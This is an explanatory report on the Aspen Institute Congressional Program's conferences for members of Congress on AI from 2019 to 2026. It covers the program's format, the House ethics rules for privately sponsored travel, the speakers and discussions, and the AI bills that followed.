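# The Aspen Institute Congressional Program and its conferences on artificial intelligence

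## How the program works, and its 2019 conference on data and algorithms

The Aspen Institute Congressional Program is a nonpartisan education program for members of the US Congress. It is run by the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit based in Washington with a campus in Aspen, Colorado. Several times a year, the program takes senators and representatives of both parties, often with their spouses, away from the capital to spend a few days on one policy subject with invited experts. Most of the subjects have been in foreign policy and energy. The program held a conference on data and algorithms in 2019 and has since held three on artificial intelligence: in Bellagio, Italy, in 2024; in Málaga and Seville, Spain, in 2025; and in Bellagio again in April 2026.

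### Purpose, formats and leadership

Dick Clark, a former Democratic senator from Iowa, founded the program in 1983. The Aspen Institute's *Congressional Program* page describes a neutral setting in which legislators can study difficult policy questions with recognized experts, without lobbying. Everything is off the record, so nobody may attribute a remark to the person who made it. In *Left, Right, & Center*, an article for the institute, Rowell (2018) described the conferences as also a way for members to form relationships across party lines. Rowell credited the conferences with new legislation and coalitions but did not name a bill.

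The program mainly runs member conferences, which bring members of both chambers together for several days outside Washington, in the United States or abroad. It calls every invited speaker a scholar, including company executives and retired generals as well as professors. After each conference it publishes a report, usually with the agenda, the participants, the scholars' essays and a summary of the discussions by a rapporteur, who quotes speakers without naming them. The Aspen Institute's *AI Report 2024* (2024) is one such report. The Hewlett Foundation's *Aspen Institute* (2016) grant notice mentions three or four conferences abroad each year. The program's list of published reports roughly matches that number, except for 2020, which has one report, and 2021 and 2022, which have two each.

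Members who cannot spare a week can attend the program's breakfasts, which are members-only meetings with an expert at the Capitol. They take place on almost every Thursday when both chambers are in session, about two dozen times a year. According to the Aspen Institute (2021), the program had held 600 of these breakfasts by the summer of 2020, and more than 40 percent of the members then in Congress had attended at least one. The program also holds lunches for senior congressional staff six to eight times a year, as well as separate conferences for them.

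The Aspen Institute gives different figures for how many members of Congress have taken part in the program. Its website lists more than 680 since 1983, while an invitation letter from early 2026 lists more than 639 at 167 conferences. The gap may arise because the letter refers to conferences and the website to the program as a whole, or one figure may be older.

Three former members of Congress have led the program. Dan Glickman took over from Clark in 2011. Glickman, a Democrat, had represented a Kansas district in the House for 18 years and then served as secretary of agriculture under President Clinton. On February 1, 2021, Aspen announced that Charlie Dent would succeed him. Dent said the January 6 attack on the Capitol had made it more important than ever to engage constructively with members.

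Dent, a Republican, had served seven terms in the House for a Pennsylvania district and had attended several Aspen programs as a member. From 2015 to 2017 he chaired the House Committee on Ethics, which decides whether representatives may accept trips like those he now runs. The Aspen Institute's *Charles W. Dent* page lists him as executive director and vice president, with outside roles as a CNN commentator and a senior policy adviser to the law firm DLA Piper. The University of Pennsylvania's *Charlie Dent* page matches this biography. Dent was still in the post in early 2026, when he signed the invitations to that year's AI conference. Representative Stephen Lynch listed the program as a sponsor of a later trip, to Kenya from May 24 to 31, on a House Committee on Ethics *Traveler Form* (2026).

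### A day at a conference

The agenda for May 28, 2025, in Málaga shows in detail how a conference day runs. Aspen submitted it for the trip that the House Committee on Ethics (2025) approved that month. Dent had 15 minutes at 9 a.m. to explain how he would recognize members with questions and how the program would time the answers. Dent moderates the sessions, and a timekeeper helps him keep them moving so that every member gets a chance to ask a question.

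Two roundtables followed, each an hour and three-quarters long, with a short break between them. Each had two scholars and a printed list of four or five questions for them to address. Lunch included a talk on a separate subject. A site visit came next, then two hours of individual discussions in which members could discuss the morning's points privately with the scholars. One speaker gave remarks at 6:30 p.m., and dinner ran from 7:30 to 10. The agenda set a topic for the dinner conversation, and the program assigned seats, moving scholars and lawmakers every day so that people heard a range of views.

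On the last full day, the members met for 90 minutes without the experts. This closing session was the one most directly concerned with legislation. The agenda describes it as a time to identify the most promising ideas for US policy, especially those that both parties might support.

Most of this dates back at least to the Glickman years, when Rowell's article appeared. In it Bill Nell, the deputy director, who had worked for the program for 31 years, attributed its success to small roundtables, an even balance of Republicans and Democrats, the presence of spouses, assigned seats at dinner and the off-the-record rule. Staff developed the agendas in conversation with scholars and other parts of the institute. For an energy conference in August 2018, for instance, Nell exchanged names of possible speakers with Aspen's energy and environment program. The obvious counterpart for the AI conferences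 is Aspen Digital, the institute's technology program, whose executive director, Vivian Schiller, took part in the opening sessions in both 2025 and 2026.

The program admits no outside observers, lobbyists, congressional staff or media, according to Dent's invitation to Representative Ron Estes of Kansas, which is part of the papers for the Aspen Institute's *AI and the Shape of Global Power* (2026) conference. An invitation does not guarantee a place, and invitees who reply late may go on a waiting list. Spouses are welcome, and Dent invited Estes's wife by name.

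The program excludes lobbyists but not companies with an interest in what Congress does. The April 2026 agenda lists the head of public policy at Anthropic and the vice president for global policy at OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, as roundtable speakers and partners for the afternoon discussions. Excluding staff has a practical drawback, since they do much of the work of turning an idea into a bill, and members have to relay the material to them. One Republican in Rowell's article wrote up every expert's main points after each conference and required his staff to read them.

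### How the House approves a trip

Under clause 5 of House Rule 25, a representative must get approval from the Committee on Ethics before accepting official travel paid for by a private organization, such as a week in Italy, and must disclose the trip afterwards. The Clerk of the House publishes the resulting travel filings, which are the source of much of what the public knows about these conferences.

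The process begins with the primary sponsor, which pays for and runs the trip. It completes the House Committee on Ethics' *Primary Trip Sponsor Form* (2021) or a later version. Additional sponsors, which contribute money or help in kind, may have to submit their own forms. Aspen has to name each representative it is inviting and explain why, describe its own interest in the subject, and justify the location. It justified the location of the 2025 conference by saying that Spain had been the first EU country to open an AI office and that Google had a cybersecurity center in Málaga. Its reasons for choosing the guests were less specific. In 2026 it gave one sentence for the whole list, citing the members' interest and expertise in the subject, and added a committee next to each name.

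The sponsor must also make a declaration about lobbyists. On the form that the program completed for a 2024 trip, the U.S. House of Representatives offers three options:

- the sponsor is an institution of higher education;
- the sponsor does not employ or retain a registered federal lobbyist or foreign agent;
- the sponsor does, but the event lasts one day and the lobbyist or agent had at most a negligible part in arranging it.

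A conference of several days rules out the last option, so an organization that is not a university can run one only if it has no registered lobbyist. Aspen also advertises having none as a principle.

Each legislator then sends a *Traveler Form* directly to the House Committee on Ethics, listing the dates, the sponsors, any accompanying family member and any days added at personal expense. The complete request is due at least 30 days before departure, but the committee can be lenient. On May 21, 2025, five days before Representative Jim McGovern of Massachusetts was due to leave, it wrote to him that it does not grant late requests and that his was late, but that it was approving the trip anyway. Estes received his approval for Bellagio on April 2, 2026, four days before departure.

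Within ten days after the trip, the sponsor must give each traveler a completed copy of the House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2022), which covers the expenses. A sponsor that fails to do so risks having its next request refused. The legislator has 15 days after the trip to file the committee's *Member/Officer Post-Travel Disclosure Form* with the Clerk, along with the approval letter and the earlier forms. Knowingly making false statements on it can lead to criminal prosecution. The legislator must also report expenses above a threshold ($525 from a single source in 2026) in their annual financial disclosure.

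### What the public records can show

These papers are detailed, but it is easy to read too much into them, especially the invitation list, which does not show who attended. For the 2026 conference in Bellagio, Aspen gave the House the names of 66 invited representatives, but its travel table lists only eleven. Three of the invitees (Andrew Garbarino, Brad Knott and Suhas Subramanyam) also sat on the ten-member Ethics Committee that approved the trip, and none of the three is in the travel table.

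An agenda, similarly, shows only what was planned. The 2026 agenda sets aside part of Wednesday's lunch for the points made by Timothy Haugh, a former director of the National Security Agency, but his roundtable was not until Thursday. Aspen had evidently moved sessions around without correcting every line. The conference's name also varied. Dent's letter invited members to "Securing U.S. Advantage in an Era of Evolving AI", while the agenda is headed "AI and the Shape of Global Power". Members listed in the travel table may not have stayed for the whole conference. If the table's flight times are right, Representative Jay Obernolte left Italy the day before the closing members-only session, and Gabe Amo and Yassamin Ansari were due to take off from Milan during it.

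Forms filed after the trip are better evidence of attendance. For an Aspen trip in April 2025, the House Committee on Ethics' post-travel form required the legislator to declare participation in every activity on the sponsor's agenda or explain any exceptions. The statement is signed and has legal consequences, but the legislator only ticks a box to confirm the sponsor's schedule. House filings for a conference of both chambers also omit the senators who attended, because senators answer to their own ethics committee.

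The filings do not record what anyone said. The conference reports summarize the discussions without identifying the speakers, so a reader can learn that someone favored a policy, but not whether it was a senator or an employee of a company with money at stake. The essays are signed, and Aspen attaches a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the institute or the program's funders.

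### The 2019 conference on data and algorithms

All of these limits apply to the program's first approach to AI, a 2019 conference. The Aspen Institute's *Congressional Program Conference Reports* page lists the report as "Internet, Big Data, and Algorithms", with a subtitle that contrasts dangers to privacy and freedom with the promise of a new future. Glickman ran the program at the time. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, one of the speakers, published an article on his contribution, *Beyond the Vast Wasteland* (2019). He wrote that the event took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2019, with senators and representatives in the audience. The other speakers he named were Jonathan Zittrain, Cathy O'Neil and his student Joy Buolamwini.

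The choice of speakers suggests that the organizers associated "algorithms" with automated decisions and online platforms. O'Neil, a mathematician, had written a widely read book about scoring systems that affect people's loans, jobs and prison sentences and give them no good way to contest the results. Buolamwini had tested commercial face-analysis software and found that it made the most errors on women with darker skin. Zittrain is a Harvard law professor who works on the governance of the internet. The conference took place three and a half years before the release of ChatGPT brought chatbots to a mass public.

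Zuckerman spoke about social media. His article begins in 1961, when Newton Minow, the new chairman of the US broadcasting regulator, told television executives that the public interest differed from whatever interests the public. Minow challenged them to watch a full day of their own programs and predicted they would see a "vast wasteland". Zuckerman drew on his earlier writing about what social media could do for democracy, and he believed his listeners had the power to help or hinder the kind of social media he had in mind.

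ProPublica's database of congressional travel lists a trip to Boston from May 10 to 12, 2019, by John Curtis, then a Republican representative from Utah, sponsored by the Aspen Institute and several foundations. Capital News Service's *Congressional Travel Explorer* lists an Aspen-funded trip to Boston on the same days by Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat from Illinois. Neither entry gives the title of the conference, but it is fairly safe to match the trips to it because the month is the same and MIT is just across the river from Boston. A weekend in Massachusetts also took much less time than the later AI conferences, which lasted most of a week including flights to Europe.

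Curtis and Schakowsky attended, but the total number of attendees is unknown. The travel entries don't describe the discussions, and Zuckerman wrote about his own subject, so neither source shows how much of the weekend concerned AI or what the scholars recommended to Congress. The conference report on Aspen's list would be the place to look for both.

There is little sign of other work on AI in the Glickman years. Aspen lists 32 conference reports for 2011 to 2020, and only the MIT report has a title about data, algorithms or AI. The list does not cover the Thursday breakfasts, some of which may have dealt with the subject. Aspen's 2019 Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence also produced a report, but the Aspen Institute credited it in a newsletter that year to its Communications and Society Program, a separate part of the organization. After the MIT weekend, the Congressional Program's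 reports covered Arctic energy, China, Russia, the war in Ukraine, Africa and food security, and AI did not appear in a title until 2024.

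## Bellagio, April 2024: the first conference devoted to AI

The program held a conference in Bellagio, on Lake Como in northern Italy, from April 1 to 6, 2024. Travel at both ends left three days for sessions. ChatGPT had been released 16 months earlier, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI the previous October. The resulting report, the Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was the program's first with AI in its title and includes a list of policy ideas for Congress.

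### Who took part

Three senators and 19 representatives attended. Aspen's list omits their parties, but 11 were Democrats and 11 were Republicans. The Democrats were Senators Tom Carper and Chris Van Hollen and Representatives Nanette Barragán, Don Beyer, Anna Eshoo, Jim Himes, Glenn Ivey, Annie Kuster, Rick Larsen, Ted Lieu and Linda Sánchez. The Republicans were Senator Bill Cassidy and Representatives Kat Cammack, Neal Dunn, Scott Franklin, Garret Graves, Michael Guest, Dave Joyce, John Joyce, Darin LaHood, Greg Murphy and Guy Reschenthaler. Eighteen of the 22 brought their spouses. Beyer's trip with his wife cost $16,378, according to LegiStorm's *Rep. Donald Sternoff Beyer trip to Bellagio, Italy on Apr. 1, 2024* (2024).

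Some of them already worked on AI. Beyer, Eshoo and Lieu had introduced bills on it. Eshoo and Dunn also sat on the House AI Task Force, a bipartisan group House leaders had set up that February to study AI policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act* (2024).

Twelve scholars spoke, each in one session:

| Speaker | Post at the time | Session |
|---|---|---|
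| Raffi Krikorian | Chief technology officer, Emerson Collective | Introduction to AI |
| Alondra Nelson | Professor of social science, Institute for Advanced Study | Introduction to AI |
| Klon Kitchen | Managing director, Beacon Global Strategies | Geopolitics |
| Eva Maydell | Member of the European Parliament | Geopolitics |
| David Rhew | Global chief medical officer, Microsoft | Health care |
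| Chris Krebs | Chief intelligence and public policy officer, SentinelOne | Elections |
| Vivian Schiller | Executive director, Aspen Digital | Elections |
| Vilas Dhar | President, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Education, health and climate |
| Anna Makanju | Vice president for global affairs, OpenAI | Education, health and climate |
| Darío Gil | Director of research, IBM | Building AI people can trust |
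| Athina Kanioura | Chief strategy and transformation officer, PepsiCo | Jobs |
| Mike Haley | Senior vice president for research, Autodesk | Jobs |

Six of the twelve were executives at companies that sell or use AI. Nelson was the only professor, and none of the twelve held a post in AI safety research.

Four representatives of foundations and other institutions also attended. One was Brad Carson, whom Aspen listed as president of the University of Tulsa. By May 2024 he was also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group. That month he moderated a panel with Himes, Lieu and Beyer at the group's Capitol Hill event, according to its executive director (Gastfriend, 2024).

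### Who should govern AI, and how

Kristine Gloria, of the nonprofit Young Futures, and Matthew Rojansky, a counselor to the program, were the rapporteurs. The signed essays sometimes show which speaker the rapporteurs are quoting. In the opening session, an expert compared AI governance to a three-legged stool, with tech companies, civil society and government as the legs, and complained that the companies dominated the conversation. The expert said university researchers ought to be a check on the companies but cannot afford the computing power, so they get it from industry and lose their independence.

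The expert wanted more public money for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The expert also wanted a national effort to teach people about AI, modeled on a Finnish online course that the expert said had reached 10 percent of the population. The speaker was probably Krikorian, whose essay has the same figure and the same complaint about academics.

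Another expert wanted to "regulate towards outcomes, not the objects", because AI covers too many things for one law to define. In practice, that means using existing law where it fits. The group also discussed liability, using the class actions against social media companies as the example. One participant objected that lawsuits are slow and expensive. Another replied that the threat of a lawsuit creates friction right away and shows the industry what the public will not accept.

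Biden's executive order had instead required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which a company can calculate in advance. Scholars in Bellagio objected that much smaller models could also do harm. They preferred transparency and audits, which would need new institutions between companies and civil society. The objection is fair, but a threshold can still select models for extra scrutiny without implying that the rest are safe, and auditors also need some rule for choosing what to audit. President Trump revoked the order, including the reporting rule, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

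### Europe, elections and jobs

The session on geopolitics took place three weeks after the European Parliament had adopted the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. One scholar, almost certainly Maydell because the speaker called the EU "we", defended the law's purpose but criticized Europe for focusing on guardrails and neglecting both its own competitiveness and the work of persuading allies to adopt similar rules. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, had drawn criticism for holding small firms to the same standards as multinationals. Gloria and Rojansky mistakenly gave social scoring here as an example of a high-risk use under the AI Act, which bans it.

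An expert giving the American perspective then argued that the US government had become one of several national security players because private companies now controlled so much of the technology. The expert added that the American and European economies could not fit together unless their rules were compatible. One participant asked whether export controls on chips still worked. A scholar answered that they were imperfect because buyers were finding good uses for less advanced chips. The scholar also called the contest with China over algorithms "a jump-ball".

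Speakers at the session on elections had recent cases to draw on. In January 2024, somebody had used a clone of Biden's voice in calls telling New Hampshire voters to stay home. In Slovakia, a fake recording of a candidate boasting about rigging the vote had spread about two days before the September 2023 election, during the official quiet period. But New York's mayor, Eric Adams, had used the same kind of tool to send voters messages in languages he does not speak.

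One expert worried more about content in private messages, which nobody can monitor, than about a spectacular fake of a famous person, which journalists would quickly expose. Another concern was the "liar's dividend," which lets a politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. Tech companies had signed an accord in February against deceptive AI in elections, but the industry had also been cutting its moderation teams and closing off the data that researchers used to study false content. The experts admitted that they had no good way to measure whether AI changes the outcome of an election, so the case for urgency was based on incidents.

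Members were more skeptical in the sessions on benefits and jobs. When scholars described AI tutors, one participant feared that children would stop thinking for themselves. The scholars suggested having students use AI to test their understanding of an answer rather than to get the answer. Members also wanted to know what they could tell constituents who feared losing their jobs. One scholar predicted that there would be different jobs but no fewer of them, and said that companies should retrain people.

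The main evidence was PepsiCo's training program, in which about 11,000 of the company's more than 300,000 employees had taken part since 2022, earning 600 certifications. This shows that some workers will train, but not whether training protects them. Haley's essay is less reassuring for office workers. He had once expected AI to affect factories and building sites first, but had changed his mind. Abstract reasoning has proved easier to automate than perception and movement, and lawyers and accountants already keep their work in digital form.

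### Three essays on regulation

Nelson's essay, which *Foreign Affairs* had published in January 2024, begins with the models that people propose for governing AI, including the Manhattan Project, the Food and Drug Administration, the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory that one expert in her session had praised. She rejects them all because AI systems keep changing and reach users almost as soon as developers build them. She argues that Congress should first decide what it wants regulation to achieve. In her view, privacy, freedom, equality and the rule of law already provide the standards, and existing agencies already have authority over many uses of AI.

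Nelson still wants oversight of companies, including continuous audits and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. She describes outrunning regulators as part of the tech industry's business model. Her example of good practice is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, which issued its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as version 1.0 so that it could update the framework like software. Another example is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which she helped write as a White House official.

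Gil also wants rules for how AI is used, with more oversight of a loan decision than of a film recommendation. He points out that governments regulate cars, trains and landing gear, but not wheels. He opposes licensing AI developers because it would raise costs and entrench the largest companies. He prefers liability and doesn't want a repeat of Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. IBM had a stake in this argument because it had helped launch an alliance for open AI development four months earlier.

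A wheel does little until somebody builds it into a vehicle, but a general-purpose model is already a product when a company releases it, which weakens the comparison. The same model can draft a letter or help with a cyberattack, and rules for each use don't specify who should examine the model beforehand. Nelson's audits would fill some of that gap, while Gil relies more on holding companies responsible afterwards.

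Makanju says little about regulation. She calls safety research and guardrails essential, then turns to what governments could do with AI. A Rhode Island hospital group had used GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, to cut its surgical consent form from three pages to one. A farming service in Kenya and India had reduced the cost of advising a farmer from $35 to 35 cents. She mainly advises policymakers to use the tools early, while they are still "relatively safe and limited", to learn where the risks are. She expected models to start using outside tools and pursuing complex goals with little supervision, and they now do. Nelson's essay cites a May 2023 proposal by OpenAI's leaders for an international inspection agency, which Makanju does not mention.

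In the conclusion of their summary, Gloria and Rojansky repeated Gil's view that AI is "not intrinsically high-risk", a phrase that also appears in his essay. They attributed the point to experts in general, so a member who read only the summary would not have known it was IBM's position.

### The policy action memorandum

A policy action memorandum follows the summary and lists 26 ideas for members of Congress. In a footnote, Aspen calls itself a neutral convener that "merely cataloged" the ideas, but the introduction presents them as recommendations that came out of deliberation. The memorandum gives no names or vote counts, so an idea may have come from one participant or had the support of the whole group.

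Some of the ideas are ordinary legislative requests: a national data privacy standard, money for state and local election officials, AI lessons in schools, and job training at community colleges. Others are more adventurous, such as a blockchain stamp on personal data, a way to share the profits from that data, and a universal basic income, which is listed as an example of a "wacky" idea worth keeping an open mind about. One item supports paying creators whose work companies use to train AI, but Gil's essay argues that such training is fair use and needs no permission.

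The memorandum also records that experts "downplayed any looming existential risk to humanity" and saw competition for AI resources and the loss of jobs as the more significant long-term risks. It does not give their reasons. None of the speakers worked in safety research, which limits what their view can prove. The summary is a little more balanced, and quotes a scholar who wanted somebody to think about the risks "that will kill us" while others put the technology to use.

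Congress has since taken extreme risks more seriously. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and would bar states for three years from regulating model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Later that year the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The House draft puts duties on developers regardless of how their models are used, which is closer to Biden's order than to the Bellagio preference for regulating uses.

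The memorandum firmly opposes a pause in AI development, which a widely publicized open letter had called for in March 2023. It argues that American companies would slow down while Chinese companies with government backing kept going. This is a serious objection to a pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one to an agreement with China that each side could verify, which is not on the list of options. The memorandum also warns against overreacting to fears about AI and cites Europe as the example to avoid. Yet it suggests a legal standard for proving where AI-generated content came from and a bill to make developers more transparent, so the warning was evidently about broad laws like Europe's rather than all regulation.

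Two of the memorandum's spending ideas have since come up in Congress. It described NIST as short of money for its AI work. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to put NIST's AI standards center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The memorandum also called for more data centers and clean energy. St. George's *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the House was preparing to vote on protecting residents from the costs of data centers.

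### The four bills

The memorandum lists four bills by name for members to consider supporting. One of the names is wrong, but if it refers to the closest match, conference participants had introduced all four bills before the trip, and Beyer had sponsored or cosponsored each one. None became law in that Congress, which ended in January 2025.

The bill misnamed the "Protecting Americans from Deceptive AI Act" is the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act*, which Eshoo introduced on March 21, 2024, with Dunn and Beyer among the first cosponsors (U.S. Congress, 2024). It would have required AI-generated audio and visual content to carry a disclosure. It went to a subcommittee the next day and never left it. Larsen and Barragán cosponsored it after the conference, but so did 11 members who had not been in Bellagio, so the two members' support is weak evidence of the trip's influence.

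The memorandum lists this bill under elections, so the intended bill may instead be the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban deceptive AI media about federal candidates. Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Julie Johnson lead the current version, which had not moved beyond introduction by June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

Representative Valerie Foushee reintroduced Eshoo's bill, the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act*, with Beyer and two others in May 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026). The new official title mentions NIST task forces on identifying AI content but no longer mandatory disclosure. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* likewise describes support for research, testing and standards.

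Beyer and Eshoo had introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023). The bill would have told the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers publish about their training data and algorithms. The House referred it to a committee, and LegiList's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) shows no later action. Beyer introduced a new version in March 2026 with Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat. He said they were trying to avoid both Europe's "heavy-touch" law and "the Wild West", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the new bill was still in committee at the end of August.

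Lieu and Beyer were two of the four representatives who introduced the Federal AI Risk Management Act in January 2024. The bill would have required agencies and their vendors to follow NIST's risk management framework, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinaro Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2024). The memorandum instead describes it as dealing with how agencies carry out Biden's executive order. The framework does not depend on that order, so the idea survived Trump's revocation of the order. The bill died in committee. Lieu, Beyer and Zach Nunn, a Republican, introduced a new version in May 2026, according to the U.S. Congress' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026).

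The Create AI Act has gone furthest. Eshoo introduced it in July 2023 to give the National AI Research Resource a basis in law, and BillTrack50 lists Dunn, Franklin, Ivey, Larsen, Lieu and Sánchez among the cosponsors. OpenAI and IBM, which each had an executive speak in Bellagio, endorsed it, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023). Committees in both chambers approved versions of the bill in the months after the conference, but it did not advance beyond that.

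Beyer and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a new version in March 2025, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). The bill offers researchers computing power and data and imposes no duties on AI companies, which may help explain why it has advanced further than the other three.

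## Spain 2025 and Bellagio 2026: from an introduction to AI to global competition

The first roundtable at the 2024 conference in Bellagio was "Artificial Intelligence 101". The next two conferences did not cover the basics. "AI and America's Place in the World", held in Málaga and Seville from May 26 to 31, 2025, opened with a talk on geopolitics. "AI and the Shape of Global Power", held in Bellagio from April 6 to 11, 2026, was mostly about national security.

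Aspen published a conference report on the week in Spain. The agenda it filed with the House includes 23 questions for the speakers at the five roundtables, and these questions show what the organizers wanted members to consider.

### Who went to Spain

Aspen told the House that it was inviting 21 representatives, 11 Democrats and 10 Republicans. At least five seem to have gone. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, certified on the House Ethics Committee's post-travel form that she had taken part in everything on the agenda. The Clerk has also published filings for three other Democrats, Ted Lieu, Jim McGovern and Adam Smith, and for one Republican, Jim Baird. Smith was the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Lieu had led the House AI Task Force with Jay Obernolte, as Waters reported in *Congress* (2025). Obernolte was also on the invitation list.

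Of these five, only Lieu had been in Bellagio the year before. Aspen also invited six others from the 2024 group: Don Beyer, Kat Cammack, Neal Dunn, John Joyce, Darin LaHood and Rick Larsen. It seems to have sent the invitations in stages, because it asked Jacobs to reply by January 31, Baird by February 12 (according to his House Committee on Ethics filing) and Smith by March 21.

### China, the Gulf and jobs

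Two speakers from 2024, Vilas Dhar of the McGovern Foundation and Eva Maydell of the European Parliament, returned for the opening discussion, which Vivian Schiller of Aspen Digital moderated. The speakers at the next morning's roundtable on global competition were Klon Kitchen of Beacon Global Strategies, who had also been in Bellagio, and Kayla Blomquist, director of the Oxford China Policy Lab.

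Aspen wanted them to compare China's state-led approach with the American one, which leaves most decisions to companies. It also asked how the Gulf states were using AI investment to gain influence, whether Europe's rules would hold it back or become a model for others, and how the United States should deal with new markets in Africa. Finally, it asked how well US export controls worked and what else would secure the supply of chips.

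The question about the Gulf came two weeks after President Trump toured the region and announced deals for large AI data centers. Around the time of the trip, his administration also dropped a Biden rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. Members heard about China, the Gulf and Africa from two speakers, neither of whom represented an institution there.

The speakers at the Málaga roundtable on jobs were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI such as the computing power used to train models. The speakers at the 2024 roundtable had come from PepsiCo and Autodesk. Aspen asked Clark and Sevilla which jobs were most at risk, what the federal government could do, and how to avoid leaving behind workers in poorer and rural areas.

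By coincidence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an interview published that day that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Such a forecast is hard to judge from a company that sells the technology, because the warning is also a claim about how good the product will be. It was sensible to pair Clark with an outside researcher, but no union or other workers' organization had a speaker on the subject in either year.

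Clark spoke again before dinner, this time alone, on the "software singularity" and what it would mean for policy and regulation. The phrase usually refers to a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind AI, the improved systems do the same work faster, and progress accelerates even without better chips. Researchers disagree about whether this can happen. The main objection is that testing new ideas also takes computing power, which better programmers can't supply. Sevilla's group has published research on this question.

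### Cybersecurity, energy and war

Between Clark's two appearances, the group was due to visit Google's cybersecurity center in Málaga, guided by José Luis Ugía of Google Spain. Aspen promised lessons from European colleagues about cyber risks and made "ensuring US private sector leadership" a core theme of the day, which suited Google as a US company.

The roundtable on cybersecurity the next morning instead had two former government officials: Rob Joyce, who had been director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), and Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AI can help defenders detect an intrusion sooner, but it can also help attackers write convincing phishing messages and find ways into a network. Aspen asked which new threats were most worrying and how far the federal government should regulate to protect critical infrastructure.

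Computing power and energy, which had no session in 2024, now had three speakers: Brad Carson of the Center for Responsible Innovation, which had also given money for the conference; Divyansh Kaushik, a colleague of Kitchen's at Beacon; and Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. They had to estimate how much electricity AI would need over the next decade and discuss whether renewable energy was growing fast enough to supply it. They also had to discuss how to balance efficiency standards for AI infrastructure against rapid innovation. Google had a stake in the answer because it builds data centers.

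A session on false content may have been cut. The agenda lists Schiller and Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, for Thursday's individual discussions of the morning's ideas, although neither was in a session that morning. AI-generated manipulation was also a dinner topic. Schiller and Krebs had covered elections in a joint session in 2024, which Aspen had probably planned to repeat. The final agenda has one question on false content, in the cybersecurity roundtable.

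Friday's subject in Seville was war. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, and Matt Turpin, a senior adviser to the defense technology company Palantir, were to discuss whether the United States should build fully autonomous weapons or keep a human in charge for ethical and strategic reasons. They were also to discuss how to prevent an arms race from escalating, how to use AI for surveillance without eroding civil liberties, and how the government should manage its partnerships with defense technology companies.

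The members then had their 90 minutes without the experts. That evening Carson was to sum up the week and offer his own recommendations, and Sébastien Krier, also of Google DeepMind, was to describe the next generation of AI systems.

Surprisingly, none of the agenda's 23 questions mentioned state law, the subject of the biggest AI decision then before Congress. On May 22, four days before departure, the House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Aspen had planned the week long before the vote, and members were free to bring it up.

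### Who went to Bellagio in 2026

The travel table for April 2026 lists seven Republicans and four Democrats, whereas 11 of each attended in 2024. The Republicans are Mike Bost, Kat Cammack, Ron Estes, Andy Harris, Dan Newhouse, Jay Obernolte and August Pfluger. The Democrats are Gabe Amo, Yassamin Ansari, Lou Correa and Donald Norcross. Cammack certified to the House Committee on Ethics that she had taken part in everything on the agenda. She described the meetings as "bicameral", which suggests that at least one senator was there, though she may have taken the word from the invitation.

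Aspen apparently began its list of 66 invitees for Bellagio with the members who had accepted, and later added everyone else it had asked. Cammack's filing includes an earlier list of only ten members, eight of whom are in the travel table. The same ten come first on the longer list, followed by Pfluger, Newhouse and Amo, and the remaining 53 are in roughly alphabetical order. If so, Don Beyer and Emilia Sykes, the two of the ten who are not in the travel table, probably meant to come and dropped out. The list of 21 for Spain could also be closer to the actual attendance than the list of 66 is for Bellagio.

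Obernolte was the member with the most direct role in AI legislation. On June 4, eight weeks after he was due to leave Italy, he and the Democrat Lori Trahan unveiled a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Sludge's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026). Work on a draft of that length had very likely begun before April, so the timing is weak evidence that the conference influenced it. Cammack chaired a task force on emerging technology for the Republican Study Committee, a large group of conservative House members.

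### How the 2026 agenda changed

Cammack's filing also includes an early draft of the Bellagio agenda, which shows what the organizers considered and then changed. Aspen had clearly adapted the draft from the agenda for Spain, because it still includes instructions to check out of the hotel in Málaga and an offer of private meetings with Payne and Turpin.

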